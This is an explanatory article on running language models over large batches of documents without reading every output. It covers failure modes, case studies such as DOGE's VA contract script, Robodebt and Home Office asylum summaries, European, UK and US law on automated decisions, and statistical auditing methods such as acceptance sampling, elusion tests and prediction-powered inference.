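# Using Generative AI in Bulk Without Human Review: Where Oversight Fails and What Can Replace It

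## How bulk use of language models outgrows human review

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one as a chatbot and read each answer as it arrives. Organisations also run the same models on thousands or millions of documents, collect the replies and act on the results. Bulk use means running a language model over so many items that reading every output is impractical or defeats the purpose. Researchers do it to label texts, lawyers to screen documents, and public bodies to summarise meetings and case files. Models make mistakes, so the usual safeguard is to have a person read each output before anyone relies on it, but this takes about as much work for the millionth output as for the first.

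### From documents to decisions

Most bulk runs follow the same steps. Somebody gathers the documents and writes one prompt, the set of instructions the model receives. A script sends the model that prompt with each document in turn. The prompt specifies a fixed format for the reply, such as a number, a yes or no, or a few named fields, so that software can put it in a table. The appendix to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) contains a typical prompt telling the model to judge whether a user's last message to a chatbot seems related to work and to reply with only 1 or 0.

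Software then filters, groups and counts. *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (2025), an annotated talk by the Berkeley researcher Shreya Shankar, gives an example in which one plain-language condition narrows 10,000 documents to 138. In another example, a pipeline groups 10,000 court transcripts by judge and produces one summary for each of 250 judges. A person reading those summaries is several processing steps away from the transcripts.

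In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They had a list of 28 codes, such as a user expressing delusional beliefs or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. For each code, the model read the message with the three before it and gave a score from 0 to 10. A score of seven or more usually meant the code applied, but codes about harm needed at least a nine. One result was that 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking.

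Public bodies more often want summaries. Probation staff in England and Wales use a tool called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise their meetings. It handled over 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026). The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a similar tool that condenses asylum interviews. Each probation summary does have a natural reader, the officer who held the meeting, but that officer may not compare it with the transcript.

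### The reviewer's hours

If a run produces a million outputs and a person needs two minutes to check each, checking them all takes about 33,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,650 hours a year, so that is roughly 20 person-years. Moore and colleagues checked a sample of 560 of the chat messages they collected. Reading all of the messages once at the same pace would take about 13,000 hours, or eight person-years.

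Checking summaries can use up some or all of the time the tool saves. The Ministry of Justice assumes that Justice Transcribe saves about 10 minutes a meeting, or some 200,000 hours over 1.2 million meetings. The ministry calls this figure illustrative, and it doesn't account for the quality of the summaries. A two-minute check of each summary would take 40,000 hours, a fifth of the saving. Two minutes is enough to read a summary but not to compare it with the transcript of a long meeting. If a proper comparison takes ten minutes, it would use up the whole saving.

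The problem is worse for labelling, because to check whether a message expresses a delusion, a person has to read it and decide, which is the whole job the model was supposed to take over.

A deadline can rule out full human review even when there is money to pay for it. In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel. He was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He told ProPublica that doing the job by hand was "not possible" with 90,000 contracts, though the VA counted 76,000. At one hour per contract, reviewing 90,000 contracts in a month would have taken more than 500 people working full time.

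Full review can still be worth twenty person-years of work if the mistakes it would catch are serious enough. But somebody has to justify that expense, and its size naturally tempts people to skimp.

### What "human review" can mean

In per-item review, a person checks each output before anyone uses it. People often describe this as having a human "in the loop", but that phrase is broader. The Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the UK's audit regulator wrote for accountancy firms, defines a human in the loop as someone who "directs, authorises or reviews" a system's actions or outputs while it runs. A person who sets the goal and approves a few steps would qualify. A human "on the loop" watches the system as it works and can step in or stop it, but doesn't approve each output.

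Nominal review, which is too quick or too poorly informed to change outcomes, is hard to identify from outside. Lavingia said that no contract was terminated "without human review", and the VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But VA employees told ProPublica that earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract on DOGE's list. An internal email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters. If reviewers of the model's list worked under similar conditions, their review was probably nominal, but the public record does not show whether it was.

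In a random audit, people check a sample in which every output had a known chance of being chosen, and use it to estimate how often the whole set is wrong. They compare each sampled output with a reference label, which is the answer that counts as correct and usually comes from a trained person. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, one researcher labelled about 50 randomly chosen conversations per country without seeing the model's answers. After the researchers dropped the ambiguous cases, the model's sorting of conversations into work, coursework and personal use matched the human label 88% of the time.

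Escalation means sending an output to a person because an automated check flagged it as doubtful. The check might use a fixed rule (such as whether a date is in the future), a second model, or the first model's stated confidence. Stated confidence needs to be used with care, since *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that it is often higher than a model's accuracy warrants.

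Organizations can combine these arrangements. *Key Work quality assurance automation* describes how HMPPS, the prison and probation service of England and Wales, uses a model to score about 80,000 notes a month on meetings between prison staff and prisoners. Each month a staff team reviews a random sample of the scores. It also reads notes from one or two prisons, chiefly where scores have jumped suddenly, in case staff have been copying earlier notes that scored well. Prisons can challenge any score, and a person then re-marks the note. The model is an older kind of text classifier, not a generative one. HMPPS tried two generative models and found that they cost more and agreed less often with existing human scores.

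An organization can also skip review and say so openly. The web version of the Financial Reporting Council's guidance carries a warning that an AI tool converted it from the original PDF and that nobody has verified the result.

### Two kinds of error, two kinds of use

How much review a run needs depends partly on what type of mistakes the model makes. Random errors, which are unrelated to the kind of item, tend to cancel out in comparisons, but systematic errors, which recur for a certain kind of item, group or question, do not.

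A company with two offices might use a model to find which customer letters complain about delays. The true rates are 30% for office A and 20% for office B. Suppose first that the model gets a random 5% of letters wrong, in either direction. With a true rate of *p* and an error rate of *e*, the measured rate is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which gives about 32% for A and 23% for B. Both figures are a little too high and the gap has shrunk from ten points to nine, but A still correctly looks worse than B.

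Now suppose the model makes no random mistakes but misses every complaint in a scanned handwritten letter. Half of A's letters and none of B's are handwritten, and complaints are as common in A's handwritten letters as in the rest of A's letters. The table will show A at 15% and B at 20%, which reverses their true order. Running the model on ten times as many letters would only make the wrong ranking look more reliable.

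The other distinction concerns what people do with the outputs. In aggregate use, people use the outputs only to calculate a total, a rate or a comparison across many items, such as the share of letters that complain. An individual decision relies on one output to settle a question about one person or case, such as whether a particular customer gets a refund. A mistake that would barely change a percentage may deny that customer a refund.

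The same label can be counted in a statistic or used to decide an individual case. DOGE staff used ChatGPT to go through grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal funding body. According to Fortune (2026), the prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Officials used the answers to help choose which grants to cancel, rather than only tallying them as a crude statistic about the endowment's spending. More than 1,400 grants lost their funding. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that one project labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union.

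Overall, the model's labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, and Moore and colleagues accepted that level of agreement for most of their percentages. Two of them still read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 marked violent.

### How a run fails without notice

A bulk run can go badly wrong and still deliver a complete table with a plausible entry in every cell, so people are less likely to notice the failure than a program crash. This can happen in five common ways.

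The first problem is omission. A reader can't tell that a summary has left out a fact without opening the original document. Omissions are more likely when the document is long. Shankar warns in a talk that a single prompt asking for four separate details from a 100-page document may miss some of them, and that details in the middle of a long passage are easily lost.

Truncated inputs are a cruder version of the same problem. A model can take in only so much text at once, and scripts often cut documents to fit. Lavingia's script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. He said this was because he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. ProPublica pointed out that OpenAI's models could by then accept more than 50 times as much text. The output had the same form whether or not the contract had been cut.

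Language models also invent details. Lavingia's tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Some of these figures were not invented but came from an irrelevant number on the page or an outdated version of the contract. Errors can also be more serious than a wrong dollar figure. In its account of Ada Lovelace Institute research on AI transcription in British social work, the charity CARE (2026) mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in people's official records.

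A fourth failure is recording refusals as answers. Models sometimes decline to respond, or reply that they cannot tell. If a prompt allows only 1 and 0, and the script treats anything other than 1 as 0, a refusal goes into the table as a "no". Refusals are also likely to cluster on texts about violence or sex, which makes the error systematic. Moore and colleagues checked for malformed replies and found 120, a tiny share of the total. In the VA run, the model returned "not found" in every field for a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients. The tool still marked the contract for cancellation, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support.

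Last, the model can change. The Financial Reporting Council notes that outside suppliers may update the models inside a firm's tools, and it advises firms to monitor and control those updates. If nobody does, a monthly figure may jump because the supplier changed the model, and an analyst may mistake the jump for a real change in what the figure measures. Such a model change is one form of drift, a change over time in the inputs or the model that makes an earlier accuracy check outdated.

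### Why a batch shares its mistakes

People who review documents make all these mistakes too, except the last, but each person makes different ones. A bulk run applies one prompt and usually one model to everything, so it can repeat the same mistakes throughout.

Suppose 20 clerks divide a pile of files equally, and each has a 10% chance of misreading the rule and getting their whole share wrong. On average a tenth of the files will be wrong, and the chance that more than a quarter are wrong is only about 1%. If one model processes the whole pile under one prompt, with the same 10% chance that the prompt misstates the rule, the average is still a tenth, but there is a 90% chance that no files are wrong and a 10% chance that all of them are. The clerks will also eventually notice that they disagree with one another, a warning that a single prompt doesn't provide.

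Clerks trained from the same bad manual will also share its errors, and a model's replies vary somewhat from run to run, but those replies all rest on a single reading of the instructions. Lavingia's prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain what a hospital needs to provide that care. Nearly every justification the model produced contained some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and on that basis it marked several internet service contracts for cancellation. The prompt also listed jobs that VA staff could supposedly do themselves, and the model marked more than 500 contracts for cancellation for that reason.

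Corrections spread the same way. ProPublica found that the prompt's only clarifications in response to past errors addressed cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts, so each one pushed the whole batch towards cancellation. But anyone who spots a bad instruction can fix it once and rerun everything overnight, which would not be possible with 20 clerks.

### Three views

There are broadly three views about how to respond. The first is that a person should review every output before anyone uses it, at least where it affects somebody, and that an organisation that cannot pay for enough reviewers should not use the tool. Some laws take a similar position. The second is that people should audit a random sample, because a careful look at a few hundred outputs reveals more about a million than a hurried look at all of them. The third is that automated checks should pass most outputs and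 send the doubtful ones to people, so that reviewers spend their time where they are most likely to find problems.

Five questions divide them:

1. Do human reviewers catch errors when the volume is high, or does per-item review become nominal?
2. Do audit samples find the errors that matter, including rare ones and those confined to a small group?
3. When two models agree, is that good evidence that the answer is right, or do they make the same mistakes?
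4. Do organisations that give up full review carry out the checks that were supposed to replace it?
5. When is good average accuracy enough to justify skipping review, given that some outputs decide individual cases?

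## The case for a person reviewing every output

The first of the three views is that when an institution refuses somebody money, housing or the right to stay in a country, it owes them a judgement by a person who considered the case, can give reasons for the result and will answer for it if it is wrong. Supporters of per-item review may concede that a model is right more often than a tired official, but they don't think accuracy is enough.

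### What an institution owes

Suppose a council correctly refuses two applications for housing support. An officer read the first file and refused it. A model processed the second, and software sent the letter. Both refusals would score the same on an accuracy check, but the second applicant still seems to have a complaint, because nobody at the council considered her application. If she asks why she was refused, the council can send her a paragraph the model wrote, but that paragraph was never anyone's reason for refusing her. If it turns out to be nonsense, no official made the mistake, so there is nobody for her to persuade or for the council to correct.

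Supporters also expect a human reviewer to help with the many cases a prompt's writer didn't think of, such as an applicant whose payslips are missing because the employer went bankrupt. A model may well notice the problem too, but an official can have the authority to make an exception for that applicant and can be asked afterwards to defend it.

When there are more cases than officials can read, supporters of this view say the institution should take on fewer cases, hire more people or give up the tool. They also see slowness as an advantage, because having to read each file before demanding money limits how many wrongful demands a department can make in a week.

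Most supporters would accept some limits to this argument. It has little force against aggregate use, because nobody owes the writer of an anonymous chat message a personal judgement on whether it counts towards a percentage. It is also weaker for favourable decisions, since few people granted a benefit would object that no official had read their form. Waiting for review also does harm, since an asylum seeker may spend months not knowing the outcome before a careful official reaches the file.

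### Two benefit systems that removed the official

Two government systems from before generative AI, both run on fairly simple rules, show what can happen when an institution removes the official from the process.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, when the two differed, sent the claimant a questionnaire about possible fraud. According to the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system automatically issued a fraud finding if people did not reply in time or picked certain multiple-choice answers. Many claimants never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to online accounts they no longer used.

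Fraud involves intent, which an official would have to judge from the circumstances. MiDAS inferred intent from a ticked box or a lack of response. Some of the discrepancies weren't real, because the software could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, making wages from before a layoff look like undeclared wages during it. The penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

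The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement, and found 93% of them wrong. A fuller review in 2017 covered 40,195 fully automated findings, of which 85% were wrong, and 22,589 in which a person had played some part, of which 44% were wrong. The lower error rate is some evidence that human involvement helps, but the cases weren't assigned at random, and the ones that reached a person may have been different to begin with. Even with a person involved, 44% is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

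Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million over the next two years. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

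Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was much larger. Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held only annual totals. Before Robodebt, when the figures did not match, a compliance officer usually looked into the case and could ask the employer for pay records. Robodebt dropped most of that work. The department told recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, often about jobs they had left years before. If they did not, software divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

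Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would truthfully have reported no earnings in the second half. Averaging spreads that income over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. The person then appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for six months, and the department would demand some of the benefits back. The method is wrong for nearly anyone with irregular work, including many people on benefits.

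Robodebt has no single error rate because the method itself was at fault. In November 2019, in a case brought by recipient Deanna Amato, the government accepted that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful demands at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that, and it promised to repay the money and cancel the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in the 2021 settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

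Whether a human reviewer would have prevented the harm from Robodebt depends on the reviewer. Officers told to average the figures and sign the letters would have raised the same debts. The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about its legality before it began. The old arrangement protected people because an officer had the time and the duty to get the payslips, but it was slow. The department had handled about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, and at its peak Robodebt started about that many a week.

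### European law

Laws on automated decisions draw on this view, but most don't go as far. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Outside those exceptions, a human has to take part in every such decision, which amounts to per-item review. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation only has to involve a human when the person asks for one.

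Regulators have long objected to getting round Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" on everything. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes advice from the UK and EU data-protection authorities that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a less obvious way around the rules on automated decisions. A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the company that calculated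 the score would count as merely preparing a decision and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

The ruling could cover much bulk use. If caseworkers almost always follow a model's yes or no about an applicant, producing that answer arguably counts as the decision, regardless of who signs the letter. It is less clear whether the ruling covers summaries, since a summary need not rate anyone.

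The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates systems more than individual decisions. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. They also need to know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence contradicts it. A firm can meet these requirements without having anyone read every output.

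Article 14 requires per-item review in one case. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, when a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for some police, border and asylum uses.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the National Law Review dates to July 2026 postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally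 stay in use without complying, unless its design changes significantly.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Until this year the UK had nearly the same rule as the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it, with full effect from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now make most significant decisions about people automatically, provided it tells them and lets them give their views, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

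UK law treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". For most decisions, the law does not require a person to review each one. But if an organisation wants to avoid the safeguards for solely automated decisions on the grounds that its staff make the decisions, it has to show that a person was meaningfully involved in each one.

The data-protection regulator's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) requires the reviewer to understand the system and its limits, take account of the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, and neither does occasional spot-checking. Even if a random audit showed that a system was excellent,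 each unchecked decision would still be solely automated in law.

This guidance is a draft. The ICO's *Technology* page gave winter 2026 for the final version, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. Human involvement at many organisations may already fall short of that standard. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that employers told the regulator their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement.

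The Act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision does not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Nominal review would pass easily, because nobody has to use the opportunity.

The UK government has set its own departments a stricter standard than the Act. Principle 4 of its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) is "meaningful human control at the right stages", and it tells departments to have humans validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. Where a service affects people's legal status or rights, AI may only support a decision that a human makes. For tools that have to respond instantly, such as chatbots, the playbook accepts testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards instead. The playbook is guidance, though, and dates from when the old Article 22 was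 still in force.

### US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, this means AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Under that wording, as in the SCHUFA case, a person's final sign-off does not by itself exempt a system from the rules.

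The law firm Wiley lists seven minimum practices in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight, and remedies or appeals for the people affected. Agencies had a year to document the practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if the agency publishes the waiver. OMB's memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires an agency to stop using a system if it cannot bring the risks under control. The seven practices require effective oversight, but they do not require anyone to read every output. The memorandum also does not bind the states, so it would not cover a new state system like MiDAS.

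### Whether signing off a summary is enough

All these rules depend on being able to tell whether a person considered a case, and generated summaries make that harder. In March 2026 Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion on the two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases. One is the interview summariser mentioned earlier, and the other answers officials' questions about conditions in the country the applicant fled.

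An official deciding an asylum claim has to consider every material fact. The three barristers object in their legal opinion that both tools write new text instead of pointing the official to passages in the original, and so "funnel, filter and regurgitate" the evidence. If a summary leaves out the applicant's account of being tortured and the official reads only the summary, the official decides the claim without considering a fact that could have settled it. Checks for rubber-stamping, such as how long reviewers take or how often they disagree with the machine, would not reveal the problem, because the official may have read the summary carefully and taken plenty of time.

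The Home Office responds that the tools assist officials and do not replace any part of the decision. In reply to a freedom of information request, it said that officials who use the summary must still review the full interview transcript. It has also said that officials cannot decide a case with the country-information tool alone and must open the full documents.

The barristers reply that if officials read the whole transcript to confirm each summary, it is hard to see how the tool saves time. They argue that any saving presumably comes from officials relying on the summary for at least some of what they would otherwise have read. The Home Office's own evaluation put the saving at 23 minutes a case for the summaries and 37 for the country searches.

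The dilemma is slightly overstated, because a summary can save time even for an official who reads the whole transcript. A first reading goes faster when you know roughly what is coming, and the summary also helps when writing the decision. But these summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, and some officials in the trial said this limited the time they saved. The barristers write that they "suspect" officials rely on the summaries, but they have no records of what officials opened or read, and the Home Office has published none that would settle the question.

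Their legal conclusions are more definite. According to the summary in Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion*, an official who relies on an AI summary that left out relevant evidence risks making an unlawful decision, and the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about the tools. The group says this "opens the way to legal challenges" by applicants, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. However, the opinion is argument on behalf of a campaigning client and is not binding.

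The barristers want software that makes officials open the original material and records that they did. They don't ask for an outright ban on the tools. They suggest that a tool could index the transcript without rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs that mention torture. They also want applicants to see the summary before the decision. This would take little extra work and would add a second reviewer who knows better than anyone what was said in the interview.

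### Fitting the volume to the reviewers

Supporters of per-item review would add, as the opinion also suggests, that if officials lack the time to read transcripts, the Home Office should employ more officials. Public bodies often can't choose how many cases they get, so they must usually choose between more staff and longer waits.

Hiring more staff may cost less than expected. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 asylum cases were awaiting a first decision. By the Home Office's figures, the two tools together save an hour per case, so using both on the entire backlog would save about 62,000 hours, or a year's work for 38 full-time officials. Recruitment and training would add to the cost, and new cases keep arriving, but the expense is not obviously unreasonable for decisions that may send people back to persecution.

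Mistakes also cost money. The opinion cites a report in The Times that each asylum appeal costs around £4,000. Assuming an official's time costs £40 an hour, one extra appeal in every hundred cases would cancel out everything the tools save. Nobody has published evidence on whether the tools cause more appeals or fewer.

The opinion also raises the cheaper possibility of using AI only for straightforward claims, where the applicant clearly has a right to refugee status, and leaving the rest to people. It says Canada already does this. A strict supporter of per-item review would have to reject this approach if it meant granting claims that no official had read, but the reasons for requiring a human reader are weakest when a claim is granted.

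## The case for auditing a random sample

Per-item review works only if the reviewer has time to read each output. A department with 150 hours to review a million outputs could look at each for about half a second, or it could pick 300 at random and spend half an hour on each, long enough to compare a summary with its transcript. Most statisticians would choose the random sample, because checking it carefully produces an estimate of the error rate for the whole batch, with a margin of error that the department can calculate. Glancing at every output would catch very few mistakes, and nobody would know how many were left.

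The drawback is that 999,700 outputs stay unread. If 2% of the million are wrong, the batch contains about 20,000 mistakes and the auditors will correct about six of them, which doesn't help somebody whose benefit claim is among the rest. Supporters of random audits reply that the sample is mainly useful because the department can use it to find a faulty prompt, correct it and run everything again. If a bad instruction in the prompt spoiled 5% of the outputs, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15 examples, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a million.

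### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers had this problem long before language models. A factory can't test every fuse it makes, because the test destroys the fuse. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out rules for judging a batch from a sample, a method called acceptance sampling.

A simple sampling plan sets a sample size and a maximum number of defective items. An inspector might test 200 items from each lot and accept the lot if no more than three are defective. Under this plan, a lot with 0.5% defects would pass 98% of the time, a lot with 2% defects about 43% of the time, and a lot with 4% defects only about 4% of the time. A larger sample distinguishes good lots from bad ones more reliably, so the factory and its customer have to agree on how much risk each will accept and pay for a sample large enough to meet those limits.

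The same plan would work for a month of meeting summaries, with a serious omission counting as a defect. Somebody has to define "serious" before checking starts, or the reviewers will be tempted to excuse a fourth omission.

Under one version of Dodge and Romig's scheme, workers inspected every item in a rejected lot. A rejected run of model outputs often takes less work to deal with, because the organisation can fix the prompt and start again. It must then check a fresh sample, since whoever rewrote the prompt was trying to fix the mistakes in the old sample. It also mustn't keep sampling the same outputs until a sample passes. A batch with 4% errors has a 4% chance of passing on one try, but about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

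### The rule of three

Suppose the department checks its 300 outputs and finds no mistakes. The true error rate probably isn't zero, but it can't be very high either.

If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance that one random output is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 300 in a row are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that works out at just under 5%. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, and the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* clean checks put the rate below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3.)

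Random audits are good at ruling out common errors, but ruling out rare ones takes far more work. If 300 checks find no mistakes, a million outputs could still contain almost 10,000, or 1%. Lowering that limit to 1,000 mistakes takes 3,000 checks that find none, and lowering it to 100 takes 30,000. At half an hour each, 30,000 checks would take about nine person-years, and by then auditing has lost much of its advantage over reading everything quickly.

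The limit rises if the auditors find any mistakes. One mistake in 300 puts it at about 1.6%, and three put it at about 2.6%. The rule holds only if the auditors catch every mistake. If they catch only four out of five, the limit after 300 checks with no mistakes found is about 1.25%.

### How large a sample to take

The precision of an audit depends on the number of outputs checked, and the size of the batch hardly matters. A fixed percentage, such as 1% of the batch, is therefore a poor way to choose the sample size.

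For a simple random sample of *n* outputs from a batch of *N*, the 95% margin of error on a rate *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 − *n*/*N*)). The batch size appears only in the last bracket, which also features in the formula that Choi and colleagues use for audits of model answers. That bracket stays close to one unless the auditors check a large part of the batch. For a true rate of 26%, the margins are:

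| Outputs in the batch | Margin if people check 500 | Margin if people check 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | ±27 points |
| 10,000 | ±3.7 points | ±8.6 points |
| 100,000 | ±3.8 points | ±2.7 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±3.8 points | ±0.9 points |

A random sample of 500 outputs is about as informative for a batch of a million as for a batch of 10,000. Checking 1% of every batch means reading only ten outputs from a batch of 1,000, which is too few to be useful, and 10,000 from a batch of a million, which gives more precision than many organisations need.

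But each figure reported separately needs its own sample. For instance, the 88% agreement in the study of ChatGPT users covered four countries together. If agreement were also 88% in any one country, about 50 checks there would leave a margin of error of about nine points either way.

Checking a few hundred outputs can reveal a lot about a batch if they are chosen at random, but the checked outputs alone prove very little. Suppose people check 200 answers out of 8,000 and find 161 correct, or about 80%. If every unchecked answer were wrong, the true accuracy would be 2%, and if every unchecked answer were right, it would be over 99%. Choi and colleagues give a formula for these bounds, to separate what the labels prove from what the sampling adds. Random selection makes it very unlikely that the sample badly misrepresents the batch. If auditors instead take the first 200 outputs, or the 200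 shortest, they can still calculate a margin of error, but it will be meaningless.

### The elusion test

An overall error rate isn't much use when the model is looking for something rare. If 1% of documents are relevant and the model marks every document irrelevant, it is right 99% of the time but misses every relevant one.

Lawyers faced this problem in the 2010s. In American civil cases, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, and a large company may hold millions of them. Law firms began using software that learned from lawyers' decisions on some of the documents and then sorted the rest. The other side worried that the software had excluded relevant documents.

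In an elusion test, people check a random sample of the documents the software rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Relativity, which sells document-review software, defines elusion as the percentage of rejected documents that are relevant. Lawyers usually report it alongside recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. According to Purpose Legal's *Generative AI in eDiscovery Review*, courts have accepted recall as the main measure of a review's quality since *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

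Elusion can be low even when recall is poor. Suppose a model sorts 200,000 documents, keeps 20,000 and discards 180,000. Lawyers check 1,500 of the discards and find 15 relevant documents, so elusion is 1% and the model has missed about 1,800 relevant documents. If 18,000 of the documents it kept are relevant, recall is 18,000 out of 19,800, or 91%. If only 1,800 of them are relevant, elusion is still 1% but recall is 50%.

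The estimate is also imprecise. Finding 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 is consistent with about 1,000 to 3,000 missed documents. In the second case, recall could be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, raises another problem: reviewers may be biased if they know that every document they see came from the discard pile. Presumably they expect to find nothing. Mixing in some documents that the model kept, without telling the reviewers which are which, would remove that cue. It would also show how many of the kept documents are relevant, which the lawyers need to estimate recall anyway.

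The legal industry has carried the test over to generative AI with little change. Purpose Legal argues that a language model only changes how the software sorts documents, so lawyers should still measure recall and elusion. Epiq's *Building Trust in AI Discovery With Streamlined Sampling* describes using random samples to estimate the same measures for the company's own AI review tool. All three companies have something to sell, and courts may be more cautious. McQuillen and McCann (2026), in *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, write that courts have not yet developed standards for judging whether a review by generative AI was good enough. They consider the older software, which keeps learning from lawyers' decisions during the review, easier to defend.

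The test is also useful outside the law, for instance in systematic reviews, where researchers screen thousands of abstracts to find the few that are relevant. In the study of chatbot users who reported psychological harm, reading every message that the model had marked as suicidal revealed the false alarms, but finding suicidal messages it had missed would require checking a sample of the unmarked ones.

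### Correcting a total

Auditors can also use their sample to correct the model's results, by a method called prediction-powered inference.

Take a batch of texts that are each either positive or negative, for example letters that do or don't complain. Write *f* for the model's label on a text and *Y* for the label a careful person would give, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Whatever the two labels are, *Y* = *f* + (*Y* − *f*). Averaging over the whole batch gives:

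true rate = average of *f* over all texts + average of (*Y* − *f*) over all texts

The model has labelled everything, so the first average is known exactly. The second is unknown, but a random sample of human labels gives an unbiased estimate of it. Adding that estimate to the first average gives the corrected rate.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 100,000 texts as positive. People check 500 at random and find 35 false positives and 15 false negatives. In that sample, the model overcounted positives by 20 texts, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26%.

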